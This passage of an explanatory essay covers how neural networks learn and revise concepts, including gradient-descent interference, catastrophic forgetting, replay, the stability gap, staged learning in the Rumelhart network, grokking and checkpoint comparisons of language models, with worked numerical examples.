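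The network's concepts matched people's more modestly. The distances between them correlated at 0.29 with those in a model built from human similarity judgements, and at 0.14 with those in a model based on neurobiological dimensions of meaning. Guo and colleagues also compared the vectors with brain scans of 26 people who named 95 pictured objects. In the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects, the correlation was 0.04. Noise in the scans limits any model to about 0.25, and the model built from human judgements reached only 0.056, so 0.04 is respectable for the field but leaves most of the pattern unexplained. Another reservation is that ResNet was originally trained with the labels of the same thousand ImageNet categories, so CATS Net formed its concepts from features that people's categories had already shaped. A category missing from the student's training was therefore not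 necessarily new to its visual features.

This design is useful for revising concepts because the vectors can change while the weights stay fixed. Guo and colleagues taught a trained network new categories this way, in one experiment using two images of the new category and one image of each of the others. Such a change cannot interfere with any other concept, because the other vectors and all the weights stay the same. However, they did not try to correct a flawed concept, and the network handles only concrete things that a photograph can show. It also stores very little about them. A better vector for "penguin" would help the network identify photographs of penguins, but would not enable it to answer whether penguins fly.

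## How does an error change what is stored?

Unlike CATS Net, most networks can learn from an error only by changing weights that many concepts share. The standard method is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights over many small training steps.

### One training step

Each step starts from the training error, or loss. For an answer f and a desired answer y, a common choice is L = ½(f − y)², whose slope in f is f − y. If the answer is 1 and should be 0, the slope is 1, so lowering the answer would lower the loss.

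Next, the program works out how the loss depends on each weight. The method is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input. In the smallest network with a hidden unit, the input x passes through a weight w to give the hidden activation h = wx, and h passes through a weight v to give the answer f = vh. With x = 1, w = 0.5 and v = 2, the answer is 1. If it should be 0, the slopes are:

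- for v: (f − y) × h = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- for h: (f − y) × v = 1 × 2 = 2
- for w: (slope for h) × x = 2 × 1 = 2

The slope for h is the error at the output scaled by the weight between the output and the hidden unit. In a deep network, the program repeats this calculation back through the layers, reusing the slopes it already has, so one backward pass finds the slopes for billions of weights.

Finally, each weight moves against its slope by the learning rate, η, times that slope. With η = 0.1, v falls from 2 to 1.95 and w from 0.5 to 0.3, which lowers the answer from 1 to 0.585. The weight w moves further because the answer is more sensitive to it. Backpropagation measures only this sensitivity, and a weight can strongly influence a wrong answer without being the reason it is wrong.

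In a language model, the slope of the error with respect to each possible next word's score is the word's probability minus a target, which is 1 for the word in the training text and 0 for all others. Suppose that after "Penguins" a model gives "can" a probability of 70 percent and "cannot" 20 percent, and the training text continues with "cannot". The training step pushes the score for "cannot" up with a strength of 0.8 and the score for "can" down with a strength of 0.7. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats these pushes as forces, which are strongest when the model is confident in a wrong word and shrink toward zero as it becomes confident in the right one.

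### How a correction spreads to other cases

The gradient of f at a case x, written ∇f(x), lists how sensitive the answer is to each weight. A training step on x changes the weights by −η × (slope of the loss at x) × ∇f(x). For any other case x′, a small change in the weights alters the answer by roughly the sum, over all weights, of sensitivity times change. Putting the two together gives the first-order rule:

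change in f(x′) ≈ −η × (∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)) × (slope of the loss at x)

The learning rate and the slope are the same for every x′, so only the dot product makes the correction larger for some cases than for others. It is large when the answers for the corrected case and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on different weights. Correcting one case therefore changes the answer for another to the extent that the two share weights and features, which is why a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas do.

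Ren shows the effect with handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network also gave "4" a higher probability for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but its answer for an image of a 0 hardly changed.

The rule is only approximate. For the two-weight network above, it predicts an answer of 0.575 after the step, when the true answer is 0.585. Halving the learning rate cuts the discrepancy to a quarter, from 0.01 to 0.0025. The gradients also change over many steps, which can make the rule less accurate. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) measured this change during the fine-tuning of language models. The dot products between cases changed in overall size, but their pattern stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the starting pattern. The rule can therefore remain informative throughout fine-tuning, but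 it may not do so in early training, when a network is still forming its features.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive a version of the rule for language models and distinguish two routes by which correcting one answer can change another. The direct route depends on the two answers sharing output words. The indirect route runs through the shared weights and can connect answers that use different words. To compare the routes, they used the rule to match English exam questions with the same questions in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish, where few output words match. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rule found the right counterpart 48.8 percent of the time using the direct route alone and 62.5 percent using both. Training on a sentence in one language can thus affect answers in another.

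This spread is often useful, but after fine-tuning, a language model may also answer one question with a phrase or fact that it learned as the answer to another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, hypothesize that the overlap between the two questions causes this.

### Correcting the penguin

A model with two weights is enough to show what the rule means for a flawed concept. Let the score for "can fly" be

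f = w₁ × bird + w₂ × penguin

where each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. A robin has the features (1, 0) and a penguin has (1, 1). The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so both birds score 1, which means that they fly. The penguin's score should be 0.

In this model the gradient at a case is simply its list of features. The dot product of the penguin with itself is 2, and with the robin it is 1. With the squared loss and a learning rate of 0.25, one correction on the penguin changes its score by −0.25 × 2 × 1 = −0.5 and the robin's by −0.25 × 1 × 1 = −0.25. The penguin moves from 1 to 0.5, as intended, but the robin moves from 1 to 0.75. (The rule is exact here because the score is a plain weighted sum.)

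The table shows two ways of continuing. At every step, the first applies only the penguin's correction, while the second applies the sum of the corrections for the penguin and for a robin whose desired score is 1.

| Steps | Penguin, trained alone | Robin, left out | Penguin, with robins | Robin, included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
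| 3 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Training on penguins alone ends with the penguin correctly scored at 0 but the robin at 0.5 instead of 1. Weights of w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 would have produced the right score for both birds. But the penguin's score depends only on the sum of the two weights, and each correction lowers both by the same amount, so they end at 0.5 and −0.5. Training stops once the penguin's error is zero, so the robin's score is never corrected.

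### Catastrophic interference

In larger networks the damage can be much worse. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit from 1 to 9, in either order. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the sums that add two. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that accuracy on the add-one sums fell from 100 percent to 57 percent after one pass through the add-two sums, and to 30 percent after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy was down to 20 percent by the fifth pass, 1 percent by the tenth and zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

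French attributes the problem to the same shared weights that let networks generalise. Forgetting and generalisation are hard to separate because, under the first-order rule, a single dot product governs both. In the early 1990s, French and others reduced forgetting by making the activity patterns of different cases overlap less, for instance by training a network to use only a few hidden units for each case, but the networks then generalised less well to new cases. If a network shared no weights between robins and penguins, learning about penguins would not change what it had stored about robins, but nothing it had learned about robins would help it learn about penguins.

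A network that gives a wrong answer may still hold the old knowledge in its weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment, then retrained the network on the ones mixed with new sums that add three (the threes). Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5 to 86.3 percent in three passes and to 97.5 percent in five, and over the first 25 passes the network made fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. Enough of the old solution had survived to speed up relearning. French notes that later studies found deeper forgetting in some cases. When the old concept was flawed, surviving traces may also make the flaw easy to relearn.

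### Forgetting in language models

Current language models still forget in this way when they are trained on one task after another without protection against forgetting. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) trained models on a series of biomedical language tasks in eight orders. Without protection, average accuracy on the tasks learned so far repeatedly collapsed and only partly recovered. The drops came at different points in different orders, which suggests they depend on which task follows which.

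Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In a "collision", a few training examples strongly contradict predictions the model is confident in. In "erosion", many examples each push the model slightly in the same unwanted direction. For example, the answer to an MMLU question should be a letter from A to D, but each worked mathematics problem used in training makes openings such as "To solve this" slightly more likely in response to any prompt. After enough of these problems, the model is less likely to answer with a letter, even if it could still pick the right one.

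Collisions and erosion need different remedies. To prevent collisions, Ren and colleagues skip the training words that would push hardest. They measure a word's push by summing the squared forces on all possible words, which gives a number between 0 and 2. Skipping words above 1.5 or 1.8 protected the models' general abilities and changed their scores on the new mathematics task by at most 2.6 points, but a threshold of 1.0 blocked much of the new learning. Skipping words did little to reduce erosion. Giving the new training examples a different answer format from the one the model needs to keep worked better.

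Such a filter is poorly suited to correcting flawed concepts, however, because a strong contradiction may be a bad training example or the correction the model needs, and its strength doesn't show which. In the earlier example, where the model gave "can" 70 percent and "cannot" 20 percent, the push measures about 1.13, so a threshold of 1.0 would discard the correction. If the model gave the wrong answer, "can", 95 percent and "cannot" 1 percent, the push would be 1.88, and even the most lenient threshold would discard it.

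Long training can also weaken a network's response to later errors. Ren and colleagues trained a model on about 100 million words and word parts of biomedical text. It then learned mathematics, programming and general question answering more slowly, though its learning of further biomedical text did not slow. Part of the cause was the last matrix of weights, which turns activations into scores for words. Backpropagation sends the error back through this matrix, and after the biomedical training the matrix passed on less of the error from the other tasks. Restoring its original values recovered some of the lost ability to learn.

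### Replay

Replay, the usual protection against interference, mixes old examples into the new training. It works in the penguin example because the robin produces an error as soon as its score drops below 1, and correcting that error raises w₁ again. The penguin's remaining error then has to be corrected through w₂. The weights approach 1 and −1, the only combination that gives both birds the correct score.

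Replay also gave the smoothest results in *MedCL-Bench*, along with GEM, a method that stores old examples and alters any update that would increase the loss on them. Methods that store no old examples and instead discourage changes to the weights gave only partial protection.

A network that generates text can produce its own examples of tasks it learned earlier. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a small language model with two million weights to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse them, then to sort, and finally to do modular addition. Before each new task, the model generated examples of the earlier ones, and mixing these into training eliminated the forgetting. The paper concludes that a network can learn something new without forgetting what it already knew, provided that it has enough capacity and the training loss includes the old data. The amount of data and the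 learning rate also matter.

Replaying everything a large network has learned would take a great deal of computation, so it helps to know which examples to replay. In *Integration of new information in memory*, McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) studied this question with networks that learn about plants and animals. One new item they discuss is a penguin, which belongs to the same categories as the known birds but has the abilities of the known fish, so it can grow, move and swim. A typical new bird, such as a cardinal, fits what the network has already learned, but the penguin fits only partly. They found that a network can learn the familiar part of a new item quickly, without replay, while the part that requires a new distinction needs gradual training mixed with old examples.

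Researchers have also found that replay can concentrate on known items that resemble the new one, which speeds up learning and requires fewer old examples. Under the first-order rule, correcting the penguin does not harm what the network has learned about an oak that shares no features with it, because their dot product is zero. Robins do share features with the penguin, so they are at risk and should be replayed during training.

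### The stability gap

With replay, the robin's score eventually recovers, but it first falls to 0.69 and is still only 0.84 after ten steps. Researchers call this temporary loss of old knowledge the stability gap. De Lange and colleagues described it in 2023, after testing networks throughout training and not only at the end of each task.

In the example, the robin's score dips because it is perfect at the start. The slope of its loss is then zero, so replaying the robin contributes nothing to the first step, and the penguin's error alone determines how the weights change. Replay begins to counteract the harm only after the robin's score has fallen. Smaller steps barely help, since the score would fall to about 0.73 even with extremely small ones. Leaving w₁ at 1 and lowering only w₂ would correct the penguin without harming the robin, but gradient descent takes the direction that reduces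 the total loss fastest, and at first that direction changes both weights equally.

Experiments on real networks show the same pattern. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, stress that the stability gap persists even when training has all the old data and optimises the combined loss on old and new tasks, so imperfect memory of the old tasks cannot be its only cause. They cite Kamath and colleagues, who found that a straight path with low loss connected the old and new weights of image classifiers, yet a standard form of gradient descent left that path at every change of task. They also cite a report of the gap in large language models.

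*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) looked for this gap in networks that learn by trial and error. The networks had to balance a pole in three successive tasks. The physics and the rewards stayed the same, but each task used a different scrambling of the four numbers that describe the pole's state. Training continued on all earlier tasks in equal proportions. With all four learning algorithms, each run 50 times, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then recovered fully or partly. The drops remained in control experiments that changed what the program reset between tasks.

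Pusch and colleagues then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between those before and after training on a new task. For two of the algorithms, these networks performed the first task about as well as the networks at either end, although performance had dipped sharply during training. For the other two, performance also fell along the straight line. So in some cases the weights could move directly to their new values without harming performance on the first task, but training takes a different path, as with the penguin. In other cases, a path that avoids the drop would have to be less direct.

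The size of the gap depends heavily on how replay is scheduled. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) measured how far accuracy on old tasks fell from just before a change of task to the lowest point in the next thousand batches of examples. When replay took place only in separate offline phases, the average drop was 38 points. When replay took place during ongoing learning, the drop was about 16 points under one type of schedule and 1.5 points under a rotating one. The offline version also answered 87.6 percent of incoming cases correctly, compared with 97.7 percent for the paper's full system. People using a network while it learns would receive those wrong answers, even if the errors would not show up in a test at the end of training.

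### Attempts to reduce the gap

One approach is to introduce the new task gradually. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) starts the new examples at a weight of zero in the loss and slowly increases it. Performance on earlier tasks dropped substantially less than with an abrupt switch. In the penguin example, counting the penguin's error only a tenth as much as the robin's keeps the robin's score from falling below 0.93, but it also slows the correction. After ten steps the penguin's score is still 0.71, compared with 0.10 without the reduced weight.

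Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues multiply a network's weights by a "gain" that rises after surprising errors and then decays. The method is inspired by noradrenaline, a brain chemical that makes neurons more responsive when something unexpected happens. The temporary boost lets the network adapt quickly while the underlying weights change more slowly. On several standard image datasets, this reduced the stability gap, the temporary drop in performance on old tasks when a network starts learning a new one, compared with three common forms of gradient descent, and kept accuracy competitive.

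A third option is to limit how far the weights may move. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) prove in *STABLE* that for certain classifiers, the correct category's lead in score over its nearest rival can shrink by at most 2C × d, where d is the distance the weights have moved and C is the greatest rate at which scores change with the weights in that region. Their method sets a limit on d and pulls the weights back towards their old values whenever they exceed it. They tested it on a pretrained image classifier that learned 100 tasks in a row, with two new categories per task, by training a small set of added weights. Final accuracy was 0.66 percent with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, and 73.12 percent with STABLE, which needed no replay. Training on all the tasks together gave 79.85 percent. These figures measure what the network retained at the end, so they are only indirect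 evidence about the temporary dip.

Limiting how far the weights can move suits a series of separate tasks better than it suits a correction like the penguin's. STABLE applies the same pull to every weight, so in the two-weight model it would hold back w₂, which needs to change, as much as w₁, which doesn't. A strict limit of about 0.35 would stop training after the first step, with the robin's score at 0.75 and the penguin's at 0.5. Older methods such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protect each weight according to its importance for earlier tasks. That would work well in the two-weight model, since the robin's score depends only on w₁. In larger networks most weights affect many answers, and both *MedCL-Bench* and Li and colleagues found EWC less effective than the alternatives they favoured.

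### What the error leaves out

All these remedies compensate for the training step's lack of information about which part of the concept was wrong. The step starts from a wrong answer and the desired one. In the penguin example, the error is a single number, 1, which is equally compatible with "penguins don't fly", "birds don't fly" and any mixture of the two. Backpropagation divides the change according to how sensitive the score is to each weight. Here the score is equally sensitive to both, so half of the change goes to the weight for birds, which didn't need changing.

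An early proposal by Kortge tried to better target the weights responsible for an error. French describes the idea as changing mainly the weights connected to whatever is new about a case, as measured by how badly the network reproduces it. For the penguin this would be a sensible guess, because being a bird is familiar and being a penguin is not. But the method would mainly change the wrong weights if the mistake lay in something the network had long relied on, such as the background it had always used to recognise huskies.

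The weights also don't record why the network gives an answer, because gradient descent adds each example's effect to them and keeps no list of the examples. A value of w₁ = 1 may result from thousands of robins, sparrows and gulls or from a single careless sentence, and one penguin lowers it to 0.75 in both cases. A person who remembered the evidence could see that a penguin casts little doubt on robins. Researchers can partly reconstruct the list by using the first-order rule to calculate which training examples would push an answer in a given direction. Ren and colleagues used this to choose the most useful 5 percent of a set of mathematics problems for training, and one model then reached 63.6 percent accuracy, compared with 61.0 percent when the problems were chosen at random. But the calculation needs the training examples themselves, which the network does not contain.

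Replay brings back some of the earlier evidence during training, but someone has to decide which old answers to protect. If a model that has learned that all birds fly is corrected about penguins and generates its own examples for replay, they may include flying ostriches as well as flying robins. Training would then reinforce both equally, and the model would learn the correction only for penguins.

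## How do concepts reorganise during training?

A network can correct some of its mistakes without new data. Early in training, it may treat two kinds of thing as one and draw false conclusions about both. As it trains further on the same examples, it separates the two and the false conclusions disappear. Researchers first studied this in a small network that learns facts about plants and animals.

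### The Rumelhart network

The psychologist David Rumelhart designed this network around 1990. Its input is an item, such as "canary", and a relation ("is a", "is", "can" or "has"). Its output has one unit for every possible completion. For "canary can", the network should activate only "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The item's signal first passes through a small group of hidden units, the representation layer. Training determines the patterns in this layer. The weights start out small and random, so at first every item produces nearly the same pattern, and training has to make the patterns different.

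*Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) trained the network on two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. After 50 passes through the data, its patterns for the eight items were still almost identical. After 100 passes the plants had separated from the animals, but the oak's pattern was still closer to the rose's than to the pine's. By 150 passes trees had also separated from flowers and birds from fish, and the individual species separated last.

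This order depends on which properties occur together, as well as on how often each one occurs. In the training data three items are yellow and only two have wings, yet the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow. Wings occur together with feathers, flight and the name "bird", while yellow things have little else in common. Rogers and McClelland call this tendency of properties to occur together coherent covariation, and they explain its effect by how weight changes add up. While the network represents all the animals with one pattern, a change that helps it answer that the canary moves also helps with the salmon, so these changes accumulate. A change that helps it answer that the canary flies also pushes it to answer that the salmon flies, and the next example about the salmon reverses that change.

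Backpropagation strengthens the effect, because the error does little to separate birds from fish in the representation layer until the weights leading out of that layer respond to a difference between them.

The same process produces false generalisations. In the training data for a larger version of the network, the pine was the only plant without leaves. By pass 1,500, training had corrected the answer "pine has leaves" 150 times, but the network still gave it strongly. It answered correctly about properties that pines share with other plants, such as having no legs. It had also failed to learn that the canary can sing, which no other animal in the data could do. Both errors faded only once the patterns for the pine and the canary were distinct enough from those for similar plants and animals.

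The same correction can therefore fail 150 times and later succeed. A correction about penguins would also fail at first in a network that still represented them almost exactly like robins, but it could succeed later.

### Why learning comes in stages

These simulations show what happens in one small network, but not how the timing depends on the data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the timing for a simpler network, the deep linear network. It has two layers of weights but leaves out the function f that normally follows each sum. A single layer could compute everything this network can, but it would learn differently.

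The theory starts from a table of correlations between items and properties. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into independent "modes". Each mode has a strength, s, and links a distinction among the items, such as animals versus plants, to the properties that go with it.

A slightly enlarged version of an example from Saxe and colleagues gives round numbers. The items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share four properties, the two animals share four more, the two plants share four of their own, and each item has one unique property, which for the canary is flying. To find the square of a mode's strength, count each relevant property of an item once for every item that has it:

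- What all living things have in common: 4 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 1 = 25, so s = 5
- Animals versus plants: 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, so s = 3
- Canary versus salmon: 1, so s = 1 (oak versus rose is equally strong)

If the weights start out small, and the inputs are not correlated with one another, the network learns each mode along the curve

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is how much of the mode the network has learned at time t. It goes from a small starting value, a₀, to a final value, s. The number e is about 2.718, and τ sets the pace of learning. A smaller learning rate gives a larger τ.

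If a₀ = 0.001 and time is measured in units of τ, the exponential for animals versus plants at t = 1.5 is e⁹, or about 8,103. The formula then gives a = 3 × 8,103 / (8,103 − 1 + 3,000) = 2.19, which is 73 percent of the full strength of 3. For canary versus salmon, the exponential is e³, or about 20, so a = 20 / (20 − 1 + 1,000) = 0.02, which is 2 percent of the full strength of 1. By then the network treats animals and plants very differently but hardly distinguishes a canary from a salmon.

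| Time | All living things (s = 5) | Animals versus plants (s = 3) | Canary versus salmon (s = 1) | Score for "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 82% | 12% | 1% | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 73% | 2% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 5% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

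The stages come from having two layers. The curve is the solution of the equation

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

in which s − a is the remaining error. As in the earlier network with two weights in a row, the slope for each is the error multiplied by the other weight. When both are close to zero, neither moves much, even though the error is at its largest. As they grow they speed each other up, and they slow down again when the error runs out. Each mode therefore has a long wait, a quick rise and a plateau. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the animal–plant mode takes 0.73 units of time whatever the value of a₀, and smaller initial weights only lengthen the wait before it. In a network with one layer, the speed depends on the error alone, so all modes reach the same percentage at the same time and there are no stages.

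The last column of the table shows the network's score for "salmon can fly", a false belief that rises before it falls. The score is the sum of what the modes contribute. When the network has learned only what living things have in common, its best estimate for any item is the average, which is 0.25 because one of the four flies. Learning the animal–plant mode raises the estimate for animals to 0.5, because one of the two animals flies. The canary–salmon mode then subtracts 0.5 from the salmon's score and adds 0.5 to the canary's. The network learns the strong modes first, so the salmon's score climbs to 0.47 before it drops back to zero.

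Training does this because it reduces the total error as fast as possible. The animal–plant mode makes one answer about the salmon worse but corrects many others, such as whether it moves. In a one-layer network, the three contributions grow together and cancel each other out throughout training. Saxe and colleagues prove that such a network never forms a false belief of this kind.

The theory also gives a condition for learning a category from noisy data. A category's score is the number of items in it times the number of properties that mark it, divided by the square root of the product of total items and total properties, then multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio. If the score is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category, however long it trains. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26 and can be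 learned, while one with 30 of each scores 0.71 and can't. A network could therefore fail to separate a small group of exceptions from a larger concept, even though the data describe the group correctly.

The exact timing that Saxe and colleagues derived holds only for their simplified network. Real networks are not linear, and their training data are not neat tables of properties. The progression from broad to fine distinctions also depends on the broad ones having the strongest correlations in the data, as they do in a family tree of species. Language models do arrange concepts in hierarchies, which *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes to how words occur together.

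### Grokking

Training changes how finely the Rumelhart network groups things. Training can also replace one way of producing answers with another. Power and colleagues reported a case of this in 2022, in small networks trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. The networks' accuracy on new examples rose sharply long after they had got every training example right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

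The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 positions, 55 + 71 gives 13, which is 126 minus 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised these sums but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent.

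By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the angles for a and b with a rule from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c using cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is highest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer scores highest and sums above 112 wrap around automatically.

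A single value of k barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, close to the correct answer's 1, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, including 35, which gives the same wrong answer a cosine of −0.99. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the contributions of these five values, and improved slightly when they removed everything else.

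To find out when this procedure developed, they measured two quantities throughout training. The restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies contribute to the output, so it falls as the procedure improves. The excluded loss is the error on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. It stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

The excluded loss fell for the first 1,400 passes, which means that the network was memorising. It then rose until pass 9,400, while the restricted loss began to fall. The rotation procedure was taking over the training sums, although the ordinary error on both training and new sums had hardly changed. The error on new sums dropped suddenly only when the memorised part disappeared, between passes 9,400 and 14,000. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorised answers, which had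 been spoiling the general procedure's output.

Weight decay drove this change. It is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once the training error is close to zero, it barely moves the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. This favours the rotation procedure because it solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok this task. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

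*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a measure with a threshold can make smooth progress look like a jump, as accuracy does when it counts only exactly right answers. This does not fully explain the jump here, because the error on new sums, which has no threshold, also fell abruptly. The restricted and excluded losses show the gradual growth behind the jump, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The measures can therefore trace the growth of a known procedure, but researchers could not have used them to predict an unknown one.

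### Newer explanations of grokking

*Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises work by Varma and colleagues, who developed the idea that the two solutions compete. Memorising needs larger weights for every additional example, whereas a general procedure needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the general procedure above a certain amount of data and memorising below it. Experiments confirmed two predictions that follow from this. A network that has already grokked can lose its general procedure if further training uses too few examples ("ungrokking"), and a network trained on close to the threshold amount of data generalises only partly. Further training can therefore weaken a sound concept even if every example is correct.

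Other explanations of grokking concern how a network starts out. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues attribute grokking to delayed feature learning. The network first fits the training data while hardly changing its features, and only later learns features suited to the task. Liu and colleagues could cause or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, and they also found it in tasks other than arithmetic. These explanations are compatible with a competition between two solutions, since the initial weights affect which solution the network reaches first.

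*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) found that the delay occurs even though far more settings of the weights generalise than merely memorise. Ordinary training stays among the memorising settings for a long time. The robin's temporary loss of accuracy had a similar cause, since gradient descent did not take the better route available. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay reliably shortens the delay, and that Lee and colleagues made grokking more than 50 times faster by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient.

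Predicting when the transition happens is harder. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula for the timing to 384 training configurations. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tried to derive the limits of grokking from how fast a network memorises and how fast it generalises. The calculation put one limit at about 168, but five runs grokked above it, at 173, 181 and 191.

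Grokking is an imperfect model of revising a flawed concept. A network that has only memorised a table of sums hardly has a concept of modular addition, since it can't usefully answer a new sum, so it acquires the concept more than it corrects one. What the network memorised also doesn't always disappear. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* describes a network trained on data that included wrong labels. The network eventually learned the true groups and classified new cases correctly, but it still retained the wrong labels it had memorised.

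### Features across the training of language models

Researchers can compare checkpoints of a language model, which are copies saved at different points in its training, but nobody can work out the model's full procedure as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compares checkpoints using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared list of latents for several checkpoints. Each latent can be active in all of the checkpoints or only in some.

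They studied three models with about a billion weights each, mainly on whether a verb agrees with its subject, as in "the women are". One of the models, Pythia, went from about 50 percent accuracy, which is guessing, to more than 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion words and word parts of training text. For each latent, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much switching it off would favour the wrong verb. They then calculated how that importance divided among three checkpoints:

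| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early in training, the model relied on particular word endings and irregular forms. Detectors for whole grammatical classes came later, and some gained most of their importance after 4 billion words of training, when accuracy had already levelled off. A model's concept can therefore change while its score stays the same.

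In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages tended to merge into shared ones. An early checkpoint had a detector for the main verb in English only, while later ones had detectors for relative pronouns in several languages. The overlap between languages was greatest at the end of training, although accuracy had stopped rising long before. Hindi and Arabic, whose agreement rules are more complex, shared less with the other languages. Most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

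These models moved from narrow features to broad ones, the reverse of the order in the Rumelhart network. The theory of Saxe and colleagues may explain why both orders occur. In their theory, a network learns stronger correlations first, so it learns the broadest distinction first only if that distinction is also the strongest. In text, a frequent word ending may be a stronger signal than an abstract class such as "plural noun". This explanation is plausible, but nobody has derived the order of features in a language model from the correlations in its text.

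The crosscoder evidence has weaknesses. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that people named the latents by judgement, that the importance scores are approximations, and that early checkpoints are hard to interpret. Crosscoders may also share the faults of sparse autoencoders, so a latent that fades could reflect a change in how the crosscoder divides up the activations. The training data are also not strictly constant, because a language model mostly reads new text as it trains, though from the same mixture of sources.

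In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied seven language models at eight checkpoints each. Without naming features, they split the activations into components and searched for a small selection that would preserve the model's predictions. Typically, 6.6 percent of the components were enough, with accuracy falling by 0.8 percentage points. Reproducing the activations themselves required 73 percent. The part of a representation that governs the answers was therefore small during training too, as Gurnee and colleagues found in a finished model.

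They also replaced the finished model's activations with components from an early checkpoint, translated by a fitted formula, and accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. But the replacements were no closer to the real activations than a simple average would have been, so this is weak evidence that the early components had survived. The components also may not match any concept people would recognise. The crosscoder, despite its flaws, is more informative for following a particular concept.

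### Can gradual learning replace a theory?

Some psychologists, notably Susan Carey, compare how children's concepts develop to theory change in science. On this view, a child's theories determine which things belong together and why, and a new theory brings new concepts. Gradual reweighting seems unlikely to produce such a change in a neural network, because it seems able only to refine or rebalance the groups the network already has.

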